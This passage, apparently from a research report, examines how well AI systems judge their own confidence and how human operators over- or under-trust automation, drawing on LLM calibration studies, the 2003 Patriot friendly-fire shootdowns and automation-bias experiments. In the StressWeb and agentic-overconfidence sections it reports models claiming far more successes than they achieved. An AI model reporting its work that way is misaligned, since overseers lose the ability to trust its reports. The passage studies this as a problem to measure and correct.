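Researchers can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or place. Guessing among four options and reporting 25 percent confidence gives an average Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 did worse than guessing, and the worst score, 0.367, came from one of the newest Google models in the test. The questions were hard but did not test how models handle changing conditions, and one volunteer is a weak human baseline.

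Models are worse at judging longer pieces of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models fix software problems in 100 tasks, then had a second copy of each model inspect each fix and estimate the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Fixes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 percent | 35 percent |
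| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 percent | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 percent | 27 percent |

The estimates also ranked the fixes poorly. In pairs of one working fix and one failed fix, the GPT reviewer gave the working fix the higher estimate about 58 percent of the time, the Claude reviewer 55 percent and the Gemini reviewer 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

A standard statistical correction reduced the GPT reviewer's calibration error to 1 point, but it could not improve the ranking because it lowers high estimates without changing their order. The corrected estimates would show that only about a third of the fixes work, but would give little indication of which ones. By contrast, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases, though not as a probability without correction.

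Growing doubt during a task was no better a warning of failure. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through a task to 17 percent at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs helped more, cutting the share of failed fixes that they gave at least a 70 percent chance of being correct from 72 to 45 percent.

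Of these experiments, *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Pentagon's idea of novelty. The researchers built ten websites and had eight models carry out tasks on them, such as filling in forms. Then they changed a rule so that some buttons needed a double click. The average share of checkpoints the models passed fell from about 54 percent to 26 percent, or 31 percent when the page explained the new rule. People passed every checkpoint in both versions. The models kept reporting success, and in the worst case claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

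Overconfidence leads to bad decisions even when a model weighs consequences sensibly, as in the mine-hunting example. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After experiencing failures, some models, notably the Claude Sonnet family, accepted fewer contracts and made more money. But every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

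### Why estimates fail where they matter most

A model usually computes its answer and its confidence from the same internal features. If netting hides the features that separate a tank from a truck, the confidence estimate loses them too. Lehmann and colleagues found signs of a related problem in the encoders trained on satellite and aerial imagery. When images were corrupted, these encoders' internal representations changed less than those of encoders trained on ordinary photographs, and their confidence hardly responded to the change. About 14 percent of their answers on corrupted images were wrong, had confidence above 90 percent and came with a large internal change, compared with 6 percent for the other encoders. The link between rigid representations and overconfidence is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder with a rigid representation was the least overconfident of all.

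Corrections don't solve this, because developers fit them to familiar data. The most common one, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a single number. The clear photograph of a tank and the lumpy shape under the net both came out as 98 percent tank because they had the same gaps between raw scores. Dividing the scores by two lowers both to 82 percent. Temperature scaling can make a model less confident in general, but it cannot single out the netted shape. In the satellite experiment, the satellite-trained encoders still had an average calibration error of about 40 points under moderate cloud after temperature scaling.

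Some newer methods reduce the difficulty but do not remove it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee, but it no longer holds when the test data differ from the calibration data. When calibrated on mathematics questions in some languages and tested on others, the method still had an error of 8 points, compared with 14 for the model's raw probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to report better estimates and found that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar question sets, though calibration on those sets remained difficult.

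Language models can also be misled by a convincing wrong answer when they review finished work. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, the model correctly identified the main risk and gave a 45 percent chance of success before seeing any fix. Its estimate rose to 82 percent after it saw a plausible fix, which then failed. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found something similar when a supervising agent estimated how stable a data analysis would be if repeated. The agent's estimates correlated with the actual results at 0.34 when the data contained a real pattern, and at only 0.18 when it did not.

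Average scores can hide all this from testers. Suppose the mine-hunting vehicle reports 95 percent confidence for each of 100 lanes. It is right 95 percent of the time on the 90 lanes with a familiar seabed, but only 60 percent of the time on the ten with an unfamiliar one. Overall it is right 91.5 percent of the time, so its average calibration error is 3.5 percentage points. Without a link, declaring all 100 lanes clear gains 405 points on the familiar lanes and loses 340 on the others, for a net gain of 65. If more than about 12 percent of the lanes had an unfamiliar seabed, the vehicle would lose points overall.

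A separate novelty detector can recover much of the loss. If it catches eight of the ten unfamiliar lanes and raises false alarms on nine of the familiar ones, and the vehicle holds on every alarm, the total rises from 65 to about 297. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing such detectors on a model's internal representation instead of its stated confidence, but leave open whether that would improve calibration. The gain in the example depends on the detector catching 80 percent of unfamiliar seabeds in actual use. Every false alarm, including any that an opponent provokes, makes the vehicle hold at a lane it could have cleared.

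## Why operators trust automation too much or too little

The operator in the mine-hunting example could make mistakes about lanes, but operators can also misjudge the machine itself, by accepting a wrong report without checking it or ignoring a correct one. The Defense Science Board discussed both errors in 2012 and 2016, and they are among the reasons the Pentagon wanted machines that report their limits. The best-documented American example is the Army's Patriot air defense system, which had no machine learning and shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

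### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two errors their usual names in a 1997 paper on how people use automation. *Misuse* means relying on automation too much. It includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss problems it fails to flag. *Disuse* means neglecting automation that would have done the job well. They also described *abuse*, in which designers automate a function without considering the effect on the people who work with it.

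In a widely used 2004 account, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when the person's reliance matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Because trust can be right on average and still wrong in a given case, they also asked whether it rises and falls with the system's ability and whether it is specific to the parts and moments that deserve it.

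Suppose a recognizer correctly names 90 percent of vehicles on dry ground and 50 percent in snow, while an operator working alone gets 75 percent right in both. Of 100 vehicles, 80 are on dry ground and 20 are in snow.

| Operator's habit | Right on dry ground | Right in snow | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label (misuse) | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Ignores every label (disuse) | 60 | 15 | 75 |
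| Accepts labels only on dry ground (calibrated trust) | 72 | 15 | 87 |

In this example, disuse loses 12 vehicles and misuse loses five. Misuse would lose more than disuse if fewer than 63 of the 100 vehicles were on dry ground. To follow the third habit, the operator must know which vehicles the recognizer handles badly. Snow is easy to see, but many of a machine's weaknesses aren't visible on the screen.

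### Out of the loop

An operator who aims a weapon by hand has to follow the target, so they know where it came from and what is around it. When a system does the aiming, its supervisor doesn't need to follow the target until the system makes a mistake. The supervisor must then notice the mistake, work out what the system is doing, rebuild a picture of the surroundings and choose an action. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People are also poor at watching for rare events and lose skills they don't practice, so supervisors tend to take over in the hardest cases with the least preparation.

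Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, quotes him in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engagements were rare in Iraq, where up to 62 American and allied Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, or about one missile for every seven units, according to the Defense Science Board's review of the system's performance there (2005).

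For 12 years, the Army had also trained the officers who control Patriot launches mainly on ballistic missiles, as it acknowledged in a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had weakened.

### The Tornado

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and a screen shows the crew a symbol for each. In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorize a launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. Engineers wrote the classification rules by hand, but a crew looking at a symbol has the same problem as a commander looking at a vehicle recognizer's label.

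Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot battery below was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed the jet's two airmen.

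The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on many models from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The IFF query got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for flying home with a dead transponder, but they didn't know theirs was dead. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters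 only through a neighboring battery's radio and saw little of the surrounding air traffic.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British summary gives about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army handled the human side of the system, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the event, but the difference matters. If a crew needed 10 seconds to read the track's data, 25 to question headquarters over a relayed radio link and 5 to decide, it would need 40 seconds in all, which is possible in a minute but not in ten seconds.

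The British board considered the crew fully trained, but on generic threats and with little practice at spotting false alarms. FlightGlobal described them as newly trained. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and blamed the transponder.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it would not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch.

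On April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, the command center logged it as one, and seconds later another battery also reported a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident". The officer in charge at the command center then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only meant to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and the missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

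Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says radar interference had created a track where there was no object, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile. Other crews had seen similar false tracks. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites an Army report of false ballistic missiles at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". On either account, the batteries could make the same mistake, like two drones carrying the same recognizer, so their agreement was weak evidence of a real missile.

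Investigators also disagreed about blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the soldiers had violated the procedure for obtaining launch status. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley attributed to hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How trust outran the record

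American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the Iraq war, and two of them, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 flights. Mistakes were still a large share of engagements because Iraq fired only nine missiles, much as a target recognizer's flags become less reliable when decoys outnumber launchers. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and the system had made the same two mistakes, only 0.2 percent of its engagements would have hit friendly aircraft. Designers had meant the automatic mode for heavy attacks of that kind, and a missile symbol deserved much less trust in Iraq, where real missiles were rare.

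Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could get in the way. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's rules too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use the mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step, and Patriot seemed to be stopping them. But Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation, told CBS that the best evidence supported only two to four interceptions out of 44.

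Confidence in Patriot grew anyway, and by 2003, according to Hawley, the Army's air defense culture stressed "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not address the problem in its training or tactics. In one exercise, a Patriot unit with simulated missiles would have destroyed four F-16s flying together. The Army drilled its crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had warned about this use of automation in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

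Hawley calls the crews' behavior automation misuse, but traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. The engineers left the operators whatever the computer couldn't handle, without checking that people could do it. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called automation abuse.

### What changed

In its 2005 review, the Board recommended that the Pentagon fix IFF, share tracks better between air defense systems and give Patriot operators more control. The Royal Air Force's reviewing commander asked for an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. According to the Arms Control Association, an official review advised putting more senior officers in charge of Patriot launches.

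The Army revised the software and tested a larger command post to replace what one critic called "two people inside a van". It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But friendly-fire errors were still frequent in the 2006 test of the new software, and the Army's evaluators judged that using it required more of operators than the training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

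### Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system defends warships with similar technology, but its crews set the automation rule by rule. They write statements that define which tracks the system may engage, based on features such as speed, altitude and heading, and whether it needs a person's approval. The captain decides which statements to activate. A ship can allow automatic fire against low, fast missiles from one direction and keep every other decision manual. Hawley described Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, as mostly all or nothing.

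*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, compares the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defense systems to show that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organization or reduce it. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because a ship has a whole combat information center where a Patriot battery had a van, and the two services monitor different airspace.

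In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but men in the combat information center misread the data and reported that the plane was descending toward the ship.

### Too little trust

After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get that permission, and Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. The system had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. Disuse of the system did no harm only because Iraq happened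 to fire no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop.

The Air Force restricted the system broadly because a narrower restriction would have been hard to write. One shootdown involved a track labeled as an anti-radiation missile and the other a track labeled as a ballistic missile. Still, effectively switching the system off was a crude response to an error that occurred about once in 20,000 flights, and it would have been a disaster in a heavy attack. Hawley warns that crews make the same mistake on a smaller scale when they supervise a system so closely that it can't keep up with many missiles at once.

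A laboratory experiment for the Air Force shows that distrust of one machine can spread to others. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that labeled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could check a label by looking at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds, or accept it without checking. For some of them, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. Students who didn't know this rated all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often.

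Those drones are 92.5 percent accurate on average. An operator who trusts all of them at that level overrates the bad one by 22.5 points and underrates the three good ones by 7.5, which leads to misuse of the bad drone and disuse of the good ones. Other students learned the accuracy rates in advance and got feedback after each answer. Their trust ratings matched the drones' accuracy much better, but they identified targets only slightly more accurately.

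### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a national-security setting. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a decision aid, either human or AI. They varied the difficulty of the task and whether the aid was described as highly competent. People who knew least about AI were slightly more inclined to reject its help. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and leveled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves.

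If that curve holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could move a wary recruit into the group most likely to over-trust it. But the respondents were members of the public, and the researchers could not randomly assign how much they knew about AI, so something correlated with that knowledge may explain the curve.

Experience does not always protect operators from trusting automation too much. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram. But it also cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag. Long experience with a reliable machine may lead people to stop checking for problems themselves.

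Language models produce the same bias in medicine. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who got unaltered advice. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered checking AI output. The trial was small and used only written cases, but the physicians had more than an hour, much longer than a Patriot crew gets.

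Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new version describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, which would put many more people in the Patriot crews' position. Under the revised doctrine, the military should avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Bloomberg reported that the military had used AI tools in its operations against Iran, and that the Pentagon was investigating a strike on a school in Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg did not report any finding that AI had caused the strike.

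### What a warning could have changed

The British board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado without ranking them. Only one, the transponder fault, is clearly a case of a machine failing without warning. A reply from the transponder would have prevented the launch, and a cockpit warning would have let the airmen follow the procedure for a failed transponder. This supports the simplest form of the Pentagon's demand, that a machine check whether it is working, which doesn't require AI.

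Patriot's misclassification of a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile is a harder case. The aircraft met every criterion for such a missile, so a self-assessment that compared the track with those criteria would have found nothing wrong. Testers already knew that the criteria sometimes matched friendly aircraft, and the crews needed to know it too. A page in the training manual could have told them. A display of the system's record of misclassifying aircraft would have reached them even if trainers forgot, but the Army would have had to ask for one, and it had shown little interest in the problem.

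A warning might have done more for Lieutenant White than for the crew of the Vincennes, where there was no machine error to report. For example, software that checked whether a ballistic missile track began at a plausible launch point could have flagged the false track. But the launch happened because an officer did not realize that "ready" now meant "fire". A clear mark on his screen showing that the batteries were in automatic mode would have addressed that directly, but it would have reported the system's settings, not its competence.

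ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely set once a system is fielded. The 2006 test fits that view, since the old errors came back despite new software. Aegis fits it less well, because its different relationship between crew and machine came partly from the Navy's doctrine and training, which a service can change after fielding.

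These cases suggest that training, doctrine and controls were more to blame than missing warnings. A warning alone would also have had limited effect. A Patriot crew that saw "low confidence" beside the missile symbol would still have had roughly ten seconds to a minute to decide whether to risk being hit. The Army had trained them to fire early, and nobody had trained them to respond to a low-confidence warning.

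## Whether a machine's report of its confidence improves human decisions

The Pentagon's demand for a warning depends on the assumption that operators who know a machine's limits will use it better. Jiangying Zhou, who managed CAML, gave an example in DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019). A rider must choose between two self-driving cars for a trip on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell people from objects in those conditions with 90 percent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 percent accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. Zhou said that this information would let the rider make an informed decision.

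Choosing the better car takes some statistics. If the less experienced car made one mistake in 100 attempts, a rider can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 5 percent. That is half the other car's error rate, so the less experienced car is the better choice, provided its 100 attempts were typical. A rider who simply prefers experience would pick the worse car despite having accurate information.

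### What the experiments measure

Researchers usually test whether a machine's confidence reports improve decisions by showing them to some people and withholding them from others. They then measure one or more of three outcomes. Trust ratings are people's answers to a questionnaire. Appropriate reliance is whether people accept the machine's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Team performance is how well the person and machine do together, such as the share of their final answers that are correct.

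Operators' stated trust in a machine, their reliance on it and the accuracy of their decisions may not change together. An operator may tell a researcher that she trusts a vehicle recognizer less in snow, yet keep accepting its labels because she is busy. Another may rely on the recognizer appropriately by rejecting its label "truck" for a tank under netting, but still reach the wrong answer by calling the tank a howitzer.

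### Pilots in simulated ice

The best support for the Pentagon's assumption comes from a flight simulator study. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 landing approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 also saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current advice.

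Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite control movements.

Unlike many operators, the pilots could see and feel how the aircraft responded, which gave them information beyond the aid's advice, and they had time to try another response. The pilots in the comparison group knew the aid's overall reliability. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a running report can be better than a single general figure, at least for experts who can check the advice against something else.

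### When the person knows no more than the machine

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing people a model's confidence improved how they relied on it but not how well they performed. They asked each of 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to predict whether 40 people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, then chose between it and a model's. Half of the workers also saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten that it would be right on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

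Participants who saw the confidence figures switched to the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, and somewhat less often when it was below 60 percent. Those who didn't see them switched about equally often at every level. Yet the two groups' final answers were about equally accurate.

The participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. The model was more accurate at every level of confidence, so even when its confidence was low, the people who took over the decision did no better. Participants had mostly agreed with it already when its confidence was high, so trusting it more changed few answers.

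Compared with accepting every answer, the gain from handing doubtful cases to a person is

gain = q × (h − m)

where q is the share of cases handed over, h is the person's accuracy on those cases and m is the machine's. Suppose a recognizer reports doubt about 30 of 100 vehicles and is right about half of those 30.

| What the operator has | Accuracy on the 30 doubtful vehicles | Change in correct answers per 100 vehicles |
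|---|---|---|
| The same picture | 45 percent | −1.5 |
| A thermal camera as well, and time to use it | 80 percent | +9 |
| A thermal camera, but time only to guess among three types | 33 percent | −5 |

The recognizer's self-assessment is equally good in all three rows, but it helps only in the middle one, where the operator has both extra information and time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that the best way to combine human and AI answers depends on calibrated confidence and how much the two sides' skills overlap.

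Extra information also has to be useful for the prediction. Zhang and colleagues told some participants a fact that the model lacked, marital status, and it made no difference. But the model without that fact was only one percentage point less accurate than the model with it, so the participants' advantage was tiny.

### Air Force experiments with students

In Shaw's drone experiment for the Air Force, information about each drone's accuracy improved the students' trust ratings much more than their results. In another experiment from the same project, sixty participants played a Navy training game in which they defended ships against missiles, alongside a partner that was either a person or supposedly a machine. Some were told that the partner was a teammate, and others that it was a tool they could direct or bypass. The "teammate" group gave higher ratings on six of ten measures, including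 trust, but played no better.

In a follow-up with 60 participants, before the game some pairs set goals and agreed on roles, while others played a cooperative version of Tetris. Setting goals and roles raised both the ratings and the scores. Neither experiment tested a confidence display, but together they are a reason to distrust claims that such a display helps when the only evidence is higher ratings.

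Another of Shaw's experiments suggests that people behave differently when mistakes cost them more. Thirty participants each received $50 and defended an area with four drones, next to an area that a software partner defended with four more. Half of them stood to lose $10 for a poor result and half $40. Those with $40 at stake intervened in their partner's area more often, but did not score significantly higher. Shaw suggests that high stakes may lead operators to rely too little on automation and add to their own workload. If so, a display that helps volunteers who have nothing at stake may not help a crew in combat.

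### When the reported confidence is wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave people accurate confidence figures, which a machine in unfamiliar conditions often cannot supply. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately made some of the figures wrong. They asked 126 online participants to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their own. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60 percent for a third of participants, 70 percent for another third and 80 percent for the rest.

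Only 26 percent of people with the overconfident AI recognized it as such, and only 29 percent of those with the underconfident one did. Trust ratings were about the same in all groups, so they did not reveal that people with the overconfident AI accepted more of its wrong answers and people with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right ones.

In a second experiment, 126 new participants were warned what kind of AI they had and were told after each of ten practice photographs whether their answer was correct.

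| Average confidence shown (true accuracy 70 percent) | Gain from the AI's advice, no warning | Gain from the AI's advice, with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70 percent | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80 percent | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

About three quarters of the participants now recognized the miscalibration, but the gains barely changed. Participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence scores, although someone who knows that an AI overstates its confidence by 10 points could in principle subtract 10 and use the corrected score. Those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers than before but rejected more right ones.

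Li and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answers without a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong score is worse than none. A 10-point error is also mild compared with the satellite-image experiments, where the calibration error under heavy cloud was at least 32 points. Simply showing a number may be persuasive, since *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites a study in which people relied more on an AI when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50 percent on a task with two possible answers.

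### Language models that express doubt

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when a language model puts its doubt into words. In their puzzle, a person who can see the target pattern but not the AI's board tells the AI which of 24 similar pieces to place. The researchers showed 210 British adults recorded exchanges in which GPT-4.1 had placed a piece. Each participant judged whether the piece was right and chose whether to accept the move or intervene.

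Only about 36 percent of the moves were correct. The researchers varied what participants saw. Some got the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. Others got an added description of the piece, with or without an expression of doubt. For one group, the researchers placed doubts on about half of the wrong moves and on no correct ones. For another, doubts appeared whenever the model's uncertainty passed a threshold.

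| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79 percent | 78 percent | 43 percent |
| Message and description | 79 percent | 57 percent | 56 percent |
| Description, with doubt only on wrong moves | 74 percent | 36 percent | 67 percent |
| Description, with doubt from the model's own uncertainty | 60 percent | 50 percent | 54 percent |
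| Original message and a view of the board | 65 percent | 30 percent | 68 percent |

The last column combines the two acceptance rates with the share of correct moves. Rejecting every move would have scored 64 percent, and only two of the five groups beat that. Well-placed doubts helped about as much as seeing the board, but the researchers could place them well only because they knew the answers. The doubts that a real system could have produced helped people no more than the description alone, because the model's stated beliefs distinguished correct from incorrect moves no better than chance on these moves.

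The model's uncertainty rose when instructions were vague, as it should. But when the researchers filled the board with pieces resembling the target, errors rose from 19 to 50 percent and the uncertainty hardly changed. The model was confident in a look-alike instead, as a recognizer can be when it faces a good decoy. The participants were judging recordings, so the experiment measured their reliance on the model, not whether they completed puzzles.

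Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave people more time and more ways to check a model's answers. They asked 192 American adults, none of them in medical jobs, eight difficult medical questions. A language model supplied an answer to each, and half of its answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of the model's uncertainty. The others saw a single score, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everybody could follow links and search the web.

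Accuracy was 66 percent without an uncertainty display and between 62 and 65 percent with one, a difference well within chance. Shading words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent. People who saw a score for each step searched the web and followed links less than those who saw no display. They may have felt that the steps had already been checked, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reporting doubt will prompt people to look again.

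*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing an AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the system was more certain, but adding an explanation of its uncertainty made no difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations raised participants' confidence but left their accuracy at about 49 percent. The participants knew that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, so most would probably have done better by copying it.

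### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many needless ones. It can set in even when the warning system works as designed, and improving a recognizer can make its warnings less believable. Suppose a recognizer gets 50 of every 1,000 pictures wrong, and its self-assessment flags 80 percent of the wrong labels and 10 percent of the right ones. The operator receives 40 justified warnings and 95 needless ones, so about 30 percent are justified. If developers improve the recognizer until it gets only 10 pictures in 1,000 wrong, the same self-assessment gives eight justified warnings and 99 needless ones, and the justified share falls to about 7 percent.

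Checking all 107 warnings would still be worthwhile if each check took away one point and each uncaught mistake took away 100, because the checks would use 107 points and save 800. But the operator would find nothing in 99 of those checks. An operator who starts skipping three warnings in four will catch about two of the ten mistakes instead of eight.

In the puzzle experiment, needless warnings led people to reject correct moves. When a correct move carried a doubt based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty, people accepted it 49 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent among people who read the same description without the doubt. On wrong moves, the doubts reduced acceptance only from 57 to 41 percent. People accepted wrong moves that carried no doubt slightly more often, 62 percent of the time instead of 56, perhaps because they took the missing doubt as reassurance. These comparisons cover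 few moves (only 13 had needless doubts), and the differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

The session lasted about 24 minutes, too short to show how months of needless warnings affect an operator. However, Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's observed accuracy influenced people more than its stated confidence. By the same logic, operators would judge warnings by whether earlier ones had proved correct, regardless of their description in the manual.

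### How far the results apply to soldiers

None of the experiments above measured the effect of a confidence display on trained military operators. McGuirl and Sarter's instructor pilots come closest, because they were professionals doing a task they knew. Shaw's experiments used a student sample and paid volunteers in military-style simulations, and the others recruited people online.

The large aircraft-identification experiment by Horowitz and Kahn also used the general public. People changed their answers more often when the researchers described the aid in more confidence-inspiring terms, and less often when practice had made them more confident in themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares US Military Academy cadets with the public on a similar task. Participants get 7 or 10 seconds to classify a partly or fully obscured aircraft, then receive advice from an AI or a human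 analyst. As future officers, cadets are closer to military operators than online workers are, though they lack operators' experience. But in both experiments, the confidence came from a description of the adviser's testing and training. It stayed the same from one aircraft to the next, whereas a competency-aware machine's confidence score would change.

The evidence doesn't show whether experts would do better or worse than these volunteers. They might do better because they know things that a recognizer doesn't, such as where friendly units are, or worse if they have less time or have grown used to a reliable machine.

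### Before the mission or during it

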